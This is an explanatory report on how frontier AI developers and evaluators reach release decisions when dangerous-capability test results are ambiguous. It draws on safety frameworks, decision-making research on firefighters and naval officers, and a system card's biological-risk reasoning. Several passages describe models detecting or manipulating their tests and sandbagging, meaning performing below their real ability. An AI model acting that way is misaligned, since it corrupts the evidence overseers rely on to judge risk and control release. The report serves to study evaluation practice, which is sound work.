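# How frontier AI safety evaluators make release judgments when the evidence is ambiguous

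## What a release judgment is, who makes it and why the evidence is often unclear

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability any developer has reached. Before releasing one, a company tests whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. Evaluators, who may work inside or outside the company, run these dangerous-capability tests and interpret the results. The results often conflict, but the company must still choose whether to release the model fully, release it with safeguards, restrict it, delay it or withhold it. The release judgment is this choice together with the recommendation behind it.

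Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Many large developers have written down how they will test their models and when they will add safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, or safety framework, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it needs stronger protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers any system that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness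 Framework* has two tiers, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the company's reasoning about risk.

### Between release and refusal

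In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used several of the available options on a single model, Astra, which was still in development. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and placed monitors on every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model.

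A larger delay followed when OpenAI paused its biggest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause partly to the Astra findings and partly to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part.

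By September 1, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It still planned a broad release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work. It released the model broadly two days later, with the strengthened protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

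Crossing the threshold for the most severe rating in OpenAI's framework did not stop Astra's release, but the company then had to judge whether the protections around the model were good enough. Not every developer uses thresholds this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts companies such as Meta, where crossing a threshold halts release or development, with Anthropic and OpenAI, where each successive threshold calls for particular safeguards. The paper also lists intermediate forms of release, including gradual release, gated access and hosted access, where users reach the model on someone else's servers without holding its weights.

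A company can still use a model internally after deciding not to release it to the public. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Ruling out a capability means showing with enough confidence that a model is below the threshold for it. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not do this for Astra, which left open whether the model was above or below the threshold. On September 1 the company said it had positive evidence that Astra was above it.

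The difference matters because developers' written policies require them to show that a model is safe. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. When its staff could not make that case with confidence, the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This works well while the safeguards are manageable, since a false alarm then means some extra spending and some wrongly blocked users. It is much harder to follow if the safeguards for the next level do not exist yet, because the only precaution left is to hold the model back.

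In February, when Anthropic (2026) explained the third version of its policy, it called this middle ground the "zone of ambiguity". The company had hoped that thresholds would mark clear moments at which it could apply safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. In practice it found the levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biological risk. Its models showed too much biological knowledge for a strong argument that the risk was low, but the evidence was not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic could still act on that uncertainty itself, but it admitted that the evidence made a weak case for action by the rest of the industry.

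### Where the ambiguity comes from

Anthropic had trouble judging biological risk partly because its models had come to pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly and easily. If a model does badly on a written exam about laboratory methods, for example, it probably cannot coach a novice through the real work, so a failure helps to rule the danger out. A pass is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because knowing the answers is only part of making a weapon. Once every new model passes, evaluators can no longer use their quickest tests to show that a model is safe.

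Better evidence takes time to gather. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which studies practical laboratory work rather than written answers, and the results remained ambiguous. This was partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models arrive before they finish. An evaluator then has to apply a result from an old model to a new one. This is safer when the old model gave people dangerous help, because a stronger successor very likely would too unless its safeguards were better. A successor might give such help even if the old model did not.

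Even a fast and flawless test would measure only a proxy for harm. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people to kill, so evaluators test parts of the process. For its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. The thresholds cover much more than these tests do. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns whether a model leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI, which no laboratory exercise can measure directly. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. To judge from test scores whether a model meets such a threshold, evaluators have to assume who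 the attackers are, what they already know and which step would otherwise stop them, and evaluators who agree on every score can disagree about these assumptions.

How a team runs a test also affects the score. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. A model that fails a hacking exercise with a bare text prompt may succeed once someone gives it a debugger and an hour to work. Incomplete elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and determined attackers may try harder than a hurried test team did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks and found no sign in five of them that the company matched its elicitation to what attackers would do. Anthropic's original policy addressed the problem with fixed numbers, such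 as using 1% of computing power for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the threshold. The company dropped these in 2024 because the science was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, though Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often fail to include one.

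Small samples add statistical uncertainty. If a model fails a hacking task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty. After a hundred straight failures, the corresponding rate is about 3%, which may still be enough for an attacker who can retry all day. Trials with people have the same problem. If six of ten novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help and three of ten complete it without, the model appears to have doubled their success. But with groups this small, a gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one of every three or four trials, even if the model made no difference.

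A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic describes AI in its current policy as a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Suppose an evaluator places a model in a simulated company and gives it a chance to leak confidential files, and the model leaves them alone. It might do the same in a real company, or it might have behaved well only because the scenario looked artificial, and the transcript could be the same in either case. Capability tests have a similar problem, which researchers call sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability. For systems that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that analysts carefully consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect for this reason.

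These difficulties compound one another. A low score can come from real inability, weak elicitation, bad luck or concealment, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Who gathers the evidence, who recommends and who decides

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its procedure. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, the central document is the Risk Report, an assessment of the company's models that it publishes every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate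 and what it means for development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints board members.

They do not have the final say if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for defending a risky release by arguing that competitors' models already pose much the same danger, so the company's own adds little. In such cases, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

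Anthropic explains at length how it assesses its overall risk, but says much less about how it judges a single model in the days before launch. Risk Reports do not accompany each new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves each launch based on the company's risk assessments, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

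OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews the test reports, assesses how capable the model is and how much risk would remain after safeguards, and recommends next steps. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In their scoring of advisory committees, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for this arrangement and gave Anthropic, which had no such standing committee, 10%.

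Both the rules and the staffing at OpenAI have been in flux. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. Also in August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

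Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to establish from outside. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and the company updated the announcement in April 2026. The framework uses safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A search did not find clear information on who currently recommends a release or who can refuse one. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 12% for risk governance, against 49% for Anthropic under its earlier policy and 35% for OpenAI. They scored published documents, so Google DeepMind may have scored low because it has described little of its risk governance, rather than because it has little in place.

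When tests show that a model has crossed one of Amazon's thresholds, the development team must apply appropriate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies 75% for their go/no-go protocols, a score reserved for frameworks with clear criteria for when a model may proceed, including who decides and on what basis. But Amazon scored 10% for having a management committee for risk. This kind of imbalance was common among the twelve companies assessed. Ten scored at least 50% for go/no-go protocols, while seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions.

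### What is known about actual practice

Frameworks record what companies intend to do, but there is almost no direct evidence of how evaluators weigh mixed results in the last days before a release decision. A preliminary, limited search of the literature found no field study of frontier safety staff making release judgments, though companies may hold unpublished internal reviews.

Outsiders can see only part of how a release judgment is made. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It wrote that the evaluations had come in "over the past few days" and that it had reached its conclusion "last night", relying on expert assessments as well as test results. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which experts took part, whether they disagreed or how much weight their views had relative to the test results.

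Two interview studies come closest to the subject, but neither covers frontier release decisions. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a scoring method. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. Participants worked in industry or universities on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Those in industry said safety evaluation was necessary for consequential decisions, but they did not use published benchmarks for it. They used red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback, and kept adapting these internal methods.

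The benchmark developers also had trouble establishing what counts as harm. One described repeated rounds of training and discussion to get clinical experts to agree on labels. Another thought that disagreement reflected real differences between communities and that a good benchmark should preserve them. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. He gave each dataset an expected expiration date, because public prompts soon end up in models' training data. The study can show that these attitudes exist but not how common they are, because it had only five participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media. None of the five worked mainly on catastrophic risk.

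*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger group of people, working further from the frontier. Between February and May 2025, the researchers interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on existing language models, including a medical documentation system, a legal research tool and voice interfaces for cars. The paper identifies ten evaluation practices. Twelve of the 19 practitioners began with what they called "vibe checks", in which they informally tried the system out to get a feel for it, and most of them struggled to explain what they did. One participant kept a large spreadsheet of scores out of ten and still said that the result came down to vibes. Fifteen consulted experts in the relevant field, often repeatedly. Thirteen tried automated tests, and one called the big public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product.

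Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into decisions, the finding that gives the study its title. Some results were too vague to act on. For example, a tester found a chatbot patronizing, but the team could not tell which part of the system to change. Precise results could be unhelpful too. One participant's team measured how well a system's answers were supported by the documents it had retrieved. When she asked what they would do if the score were 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. No one answered when she asked whether they would pull the product over bad scores.

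Van der Maden and colleagues argue that this kind of informal judgment is a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems and should be supported rather than replaced. Their interviews show that practitioners depend on and value it. The researchers did not test whether the vibe checks were right, so their argument for keeping them is based on the participants' accounts and the weakness of the alternatives.

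Unlike most of these teams, frontier developers link thresholds to safeguards before they see the results. This helps when a result is clear, but when it neither confirms a dangerous capability nor rules it out, their evaluators face much the same question as the team with the score of 0.5, with far more at stake.

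## How fire commanders, clinicians and military officers decide

Researchers have hardly studied how safety staff at AI companies make release judgments, but they have spent four decades studying other people who must act on incomplete information when a mistake could kill. This field, naturalistic decision making, describes how experienced people decide at work, often with unclear goals, changing conditions and little time. Its founders were reacting against rational choice, a textbook method in which a person lists the options, scores each against weighted criteria and picks the one with the highest total. Attempts to train people in that method or build decision aids around it had disappointed the US Army, and in 1985 its research institute began funding studies of what experts do instead. Gary Klein, a psychologist whose company ran several of these studies, gives this history in *Making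 Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997).

Experts often struggle to explain their judgment in general terms, so the field's main interview technique, the critical decision method, starts from one hard case. The interviewer asks for an incident that tested the person's skill and listens to the whole story without interrupting. The two then go back over it to build a timeline of what happened, how long each stage took and what the person could see, hear or feel. Next the interviewer picks out the decision points, the moments when someone could have acted differently. For each one, the interviewer asks what the person was trying to achieve, what they knew, what else they considered, how they chose and what a less experienced colleague might have done. The researchers then write up the incident and sort each decision by the strategy behind it.

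### The fireground study

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) used an early form of this method with 26 fire officers. The officers averaged 23 years of experience, and none had less than 12. They described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, in which the researchers found 156 decision points. The officers made about 78% of these decisions in under a minute.

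Most fire commanders said they had not chosen between options at all. The researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two options, and had thought this a radical guess. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the commanders recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. They compared options side by side at 18 points (just under 12%) and had to invent a response at the other 11. When they did compare options, they usually decided on a single consideration, such as safety or speed.

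| Decision points | Recognized | Compared options | Invented a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents (156) | 127 (81%) | 18 (12%) | 11 (7%) |
| Without the pumping-station fire (134) | 117 (87%) | 10 (7%) | 7 (5%) |
| Pumping-station fire alone (22) | 10 (45%) | 8 (36%) | 4 (18%) |

Later accounts give different figures, mainly because some leave out a week-long fire at an oil pumping station. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, by ShadowBox Training, a company that teaches decision skills, reports 117 recognized decisions out of 134. It also attributes most of the decisions that did not fit the pattern to the pumping-station fire, but in the original counts only 12 of the 29 such decisions came from that fire. In 1997 Klein went further and wrote that the commanders reported making no comparisons "at all". The original figure of under 12% is the safest to quote.

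That figure also depends on what counts as a decision. The officers rarely mentioned alternatives, so interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried and sometimes suggested an option themselves. Klein and colleagues say in their discussion that officers identified more than one option at only 28 points and compared options at 16 of them (their table has 18). So when commanders did see more than one option, they compared them more than half the time. The 81% describes how experts handle moments when a beginner could go wrong, and shouldn't be read as the share of difficult choices that experts settle by recognition.

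### Three forms of a recognition-primed decision

The researchers developed the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. When experts recognize a situation, they know which clues matter, what will probably happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do in it. The model has three forms, which differ in how much more thinking the expert has to do. A 1981 fire in a four-story apartment building illustrates all three.

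In a simple match, the expert recognizes the situation and acts. For example, a fire captain went down to a basement and found flames climbing a clothes chute. He knew that crews should attack a fire climbing a shaft from above, so he immediately sent for a hose to go in at the second floor.

If events do not fit the pattern, the expert has to diagnose the situation, often by building a story that connects the clues. The captain's crews reported that the fire had passed the first floor, then the second, then the third. From the front of the building, he saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He pictured the fire rising up the chute, hitting the top ceiling and spreading along the hall toward him. He concluded that he could no longer contain it without great risk to the residents, so he called for more crews and made evacuation his main goal.

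In the remaining form, the expert understands the situation but tests a response by imagining how it would play out. The captain now needed hoses at the front to protect the stairs. His own were at the back and full of water, and he realized that dragging them around would take longer than waiting for the new crews. He gave the new crews the job, and about 20 people got out.

This last step comes close to comparing two options. A clearer example of considering one option at a time is the rescue of a semiconscious woman who lay face down across the bars of a highway sign. The lieutenant in charge imagined using a standard harness but rejected it because his crew would have to turn her over to fasten it. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason and could find no simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which buckles from behind. This all took him less than a minute. The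 belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Considering one option at a time let him decide quickly, but he overlooked a better option, tying a rope to her wrists, which he thought of only afterward.

### Working out what is happening

In both incidents, much of the skill was in working out what was happening. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) found the same emphasis among officers on Aegis cruisers, US Navy warships with an advanced air-defense system. The combat information center is the room where officers track nearby aircraft and ships and decide how to respond. The researchers interviewed 31 experienced personnel about 14 real incidents, using the critical decision method, and identified 183 decisions. In 103 of these, the officers were deciding what was happening rather than what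 to do.

Officers judged situations in two ways. In feature matching, they compared what the sensors showed with patterns they already knew, such as the speed, height and route of an ordinary airliner. When no known pattern fit, they built a story to explain the facts. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) puts the split at 87% feature matching to 12% story building. Once the officers had judged the situation, they compared multiple options in only 5% of their decisions about what to do, partly because the rules of engagement already tied tactics to situations.

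Experts cannot always say what they have recognized. One fire captain was spraying a house fire when he noticed that the water was having little effect and that the room was unusually hot and quiet. He ordered his men out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The captain credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they do in a normal house fire.

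In medicine, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter looked for clues of this kind in a 1993 study of 22 nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who had an average of 13 years' experience. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports that the nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests confirmed them. The researchers identified the signs the nurses used, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing literature. This is good evidence that experienced staff can know something useful that the textbooks lack. To measure the nurses' accuracy, researchers would have to record every suspicion, including those about babies who turned out to be healthy.

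### Slow decisions made by teams

The pumping-station fire looks much more like a release judgment than these rapid decisions. In midwinter, an oil tank ruptured and caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns and found no water on the site, very little foam and no one clearly in command. None of them had seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, then stopped for a third day just to plan. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had handled fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

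Klein and colleagues wrote that the firefighters at the pumping station deliberated over roughly 59% of their decisions, almost always in a group. Their table gives a lower figure of 8 out of 22 decisions (36%), or 12 (55%) if we include responses the firefighters had to invent. On any of these counts, recognition accounted for a much smaller share of decisions than at the other incidents.

*Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990), a larger study, examined slow decisions made by people who did have the right experience. Two observers lived for eight days with command teams fighting a group of forest fires that burned for a month and covered more than 25,000 acres. The study collected 110 decision points from 17 commanders, who had a median of 24 years' experience. The commanders relied on recognition both to understand the situation and to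 choose a response at 51% of the decision points, and compared possible responses side by side at 45%.

The difference from the earlier 81% is partly due to method. The first study had no separate code for how a commander understood the situation, so a commander could weigh rival explanations of a fire and still count as having recognized what to do. Applying that looser rule to the forest fires raises the recognition figure only from 51% to 55%. The researchers also counted a decision as a comparison if it involved any comparison, and in 41 of 54 such cases the commander had used recognition too. Even so, the contrast with the city fires is large. The researchers had predicted it because the forest fire commanders had more time and had to coordinate with many more people.

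How often commanders compared options also depended on the subject of the decision. They did so in 38% of decisions within their own job, such as where to put a fire line, and in 61% of organizational decisions, such as how to win another team's support for a change of strategy. Taynor and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, since the commanders had spent longer learning to fight fires than to manage organizations. Conflicting interests may also explain it, because a commander who must satisfy several groups has a reason to compare options regardless of experience.

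### Objections to the evidence

Nearly all of these findings come from what people told interviewers afterward, and people may misremember their thinking or never have been aware of it. Klein and colleagues replied that they asked officers what they had seen and thought at particular moments, rather than simply why they had acted. They also looked for signs of deliberation before asking about anything else. Officers kept denying that they had weighed alternatives even when the interviewers suggested some. Still, the researchers offered their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model, and they did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

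The forest-fire study answered some of these doubts. Two people separately coded how commanders had chosen a response in a sample of 18 decisions, and they agreed on 94% of them. The researchers also compared decisions they had asked about during the fire, mostly within two days, with those they asked about three or five months later. The early interviews contained somewhat more instant decisions, though the difference was not statistically significant. If delay distorts these accounts, it may make commanders sound more deliberate than they were. Commanders may also have mostly remembered, months later, the decisions that had taken longest.

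The choice of experts is harder to defend. Researchers selected officers by rank and experience, and some fire departments chose which officers the researchers could interview. A long career does not prove that someone's judgments are better than a colleague's. The fireground researchers also did not set out to measure whether the decisions were correct. It is very hard to discover when the experts are wrong because, as Klein explains, the field concentrates on tasks with no right answer and treats the experts' own strategies as the standard.

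Klein's best reply to doubts about accuracy is a study of chess players. He and his colleagues gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions each and recorded the first move each player mentioned for each position. Of the 64 first moves, 41 (64%) were moves that grandmasters had already judged acceptable, compared with 16% of all legal moves. So an expert's first idea can be much better than chance. But more than a third of the first moves were not good enough, and chess players learn from many games with clear results.

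The naval research casts doubt on another of Klein's claims, that experienced people do not show the kinds of bias psychologists find in the laboratory. Morrison and colleagues reviewed tests with experienced officers in simulated missions and reported that some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever new information came in. Others judged an aircraft by old intelligence or by what similar aircraft had done. Klein had found a related error when he reviewed 25 poor decisions for *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995). Inexperience was by far the most common cause, but some people had all the information they needed and explained away each warning sign.

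### How a release judgment compares

Evaluators usually have far more time to make a release judgment than fire commanders have at a house fire. OpenAI released Astra almost four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability. In that time, a team can compare several options, consult outsiders and write down its reasons. Klein suggests comparing options when people have ample time, must justify their choice, need to reconcile different priorities or want the best option rather than a workable one. Recognition is better suited to experienced people facing time pressure, changing conditions and vague goals. Release judgments share some of those features, since thresholds can be vague and new results keep arriving. But the time available, the need to justify the result and evaluators' limited experience strongly favor comparison.

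A city fire commander may have attended hundreds of house fires, enough for them to merge in his memory into a general type. Frontier developers make only a few major releases a year, and each model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. Evaluators may therefore have to reason from one or two remembered cases, as Klein and colleagues expected less experienced people to do. Someone who has read thousands of test transcripts may well recognize a broken tool or a model that gave up early, so an evaluator could be expert at reading results and still be close to a novice at deciding whether to release. The firefighters at the pumping station could call in people who had seen such a fire before, but evaluators facing a new and dangerous AI capability may have no such people to call.

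Fire commanders also find out quickly when they are wrong. At a fire in a plastics factory, one officer expected the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source. It stayed dark, so he knew the fire was deeper inside. After a model release, by contrast, serious misuse may take months to discover, and investigators may not be able to trace it to the model. If the company withholds the model, it may never learn whether its caution was necessary. Quick feedback is one of the conditions for trusting intuition, so this difference is a strong reason not to rely on a release team's instinct.

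The teamwork behind release judgments is more like fighting forest fires than city fires. Evaluators, advisers and executives each hold part of the evidence or the authority, and they may want different things. The forest-fire commanders managed this well, but they belonged to standing teams whose members had fought fires together for years and knew whose reports to trust. Safety teams at AI companies have had much less time to learn this.

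Waiting also has different consequences for fire commanders and AI companies. A fire grows while the commander thinks, so acting on a workable plan now is often better than waiting for an ideal one. Delaying a release costs the company money and keeps a useful product from customers, but a model kept under tight control does not usually become more dangerous during the delay. If users reach a released model through the company's servers, the company can later tighten the filters or withdraw access, though it cannot undo harm already done. If it has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

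None of these studies shows how expert judgment holds up under commercial pressure. Klein and colleagues noticed a bias in fire commanders, who tend to keep fighting a fire after they should have given up on the building. But fire commanders do not work for a company that profits if they judge the building safe. They do well by considering options one at a time and stopping at the first that seems workable. At an AI company preparing a launch, the first option to come to mind will probably be release with safeguards. A team that uses the same method may therefore never seriously consider delay, and the method could favor whatever the company already wanted to do.

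The findings about understanding a situation carry over to AI evaluation better than those about choosing a response. Company frameworks, like the Navy's rules of engagement, settle part of the response in advance, so the hard question is often what the evidence means. Since a low score can have several causes, an evaluator has to build an explanation that also accounts for the other results. To help with this kind of problem, the naval researchers designed a display that listed the evidence for and against each assessment of an aircraft, along with the assumptions needed to accept it. Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the whole system with eight expert teams, who identified more of the critical contacts early on when they had it. The researchers could not tell how much any single part of the display contributed, but evaluators could easily copy the list.

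Imagining a plan in action also suits release judgments, and evaluators have time to do it as a group. They could hold a premortem, for example, in which people assume that a plan has failed and explain why. Researchers could use the critical decision method to help fill the gap in research on evaluators, interviewing them within days of a release judgment, while their memories are fresh and before anyone knows how it turned out.

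## How mixed test results become a judgment: the case of Claude Mythos 5

No one seems to have published interviews of that kind yet, but a few system cards explain a judgment in enough detail to follow it step by step. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 9, 2026). Both are the same underlying model. Anthropic released it to the public with extra safeguards as Fable 5, and to a few vetted partners with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5. Before the launch, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It decided that the model could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

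Anthropic calls its threshold for new weapons CB-2. It already treated the model as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold for help with known weapons.

The steps in Anthropic's reasoning rely on different kinds of support. Some steps rely on measurements of what happened in a test, and others on analogies that apply a result to something nobody tested. Still others rely on trends across earlier models and this one, or on the experience of people who have worked with such models.

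### Evidence that the model had crossed the threshold

The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise about a plant disease. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to make plants resist an imaginary engineered version of rice blast, a fungal disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

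The ranking is based on a small sample. Generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the two groups were equally good, and somewhat less often if specialists kept a modest advantage. Anthropic took the result as evidence that access to the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge. That assumes the specialists would have ranked higher without the model, which is plausible, but Anthropic did not report any comparison pairs that worked without it. The time saved is the graders' estimate, since nobody produced the same plans by hand.

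This result applies to weapons only by analogy. Planning a long biological project in an unfamiliar specialty is a similar task whether the aim is to protect a crop or to cause harm. But researchers publish most of what they learn about crop diseases, while much of what a weapons team would need is secret or was never written down, so a model that is good at using published work may help a weapons team less.

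Several other tests contributed to the judgment.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological scenario trial | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Teams reported moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Chemistry trial | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three with only the internet | The model gave substantial help compared with the internet alone |
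| RNA design | Eight attempts by the model, compared with 57 people | Average above the 75th percentile of people for design and above the 90th for prediction |
| Virus-shell prediction | Eight attempts in each of five conditions, with no human comparison | Best median score of any model tested, in every condition |

Anthropic ran the last two tests with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, using unpublished sequences so that the model could not have memorized the answers. In the RNA test, the model received a set of sequences, each with a score from an unnamed experiment. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. In one of its eight attempts, it designed a better sequence than the best human had. In the other test, the model had to estimate which of 1,000 altered versions of a virus's outer shell would assemble properly. The virus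 is harmless, and doctors use it to deliver gene therapy.

In the virus test, Mythos 5 also did not show a weakness that had been reassuring in earlier Claude models. In some conditions, Anthropic supplied public data about a different variety of the virus, which could mislead a model that relied on it too heavily. Earlier models did worse with these data than without them, which Anthropic had taken as evidence of poor judgment about which tools to use. Mythos 5's performance stayed steady with the added data. The trend across models was therefore toward the threshold, although the test covers only a narrow skill. Anthropic describes both sequence tests as early indicators of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for designing a weapon.

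Experts in biological and chemical defense also tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated its responses. They called it the strongest model they had evaluated. Two biologists rated it at or above the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and several reviewers said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. A separate panel from the consulting firm Deloitte thought it outperformed Mythos Preview, Anthropic's previous frontier model. These ratings are expert opinions expressed as numbers, and they depend on each reviewer's sense of what a good specialist can do.

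### Evidence that it fell short

The same reviewers found serious weaknesses. According to Anthropic, the model reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely suggested anything the reviewers considered new. It also favored complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. When it went beyond the literature, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation.

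The model's strategic judgment was also poor. It tended to accept the user's framing of a problem, and it sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on anyway. Reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise or withdraw optimistic plans, and it missed how errors build up across a project's many steps. Anthropic considered the weak ideas and poor judgment the most disqualifying limitations. The company gave less weight to other faults, such as invented citations and a tendency to forget constraints in long sessions, because it expected that better prompts and software could reduce them.

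Most of this evidence is the reported experience of people who had spent hours working with the model. The five-team trial adds a measurement, since close examination found critical gaps in every team's plan. However, the threshold compares the model with a world-leading specialist, and no team in the trial had one. Plans written with a specialist's help might also have had critical gaps.

Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work. It listed this among the model's limitations, as something that made the other two worse. But it is a gap in the evidence, since laboratory work might show that the graders had rated a plan too high or too low. An evaluator could reasonably treat this gap as a reason for less confidence in any conclusion, including that the model fell short.

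Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results from short tests because of two lessons from its own experience. First, AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. The company knows this best from software engineering and believes it holds in biology too, so its argument is partly an analogy. Second, people still need scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several attempts to get a model's best scientific work. The model's performance dropped quickly when users steered it badly.

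The point about skilled users is weaker than it seems because CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire people who are good with language models and let them practice for months. The plant-disease exercise paired each biologist with such a person for only 16 hours.

### From the evidence to the conclusion

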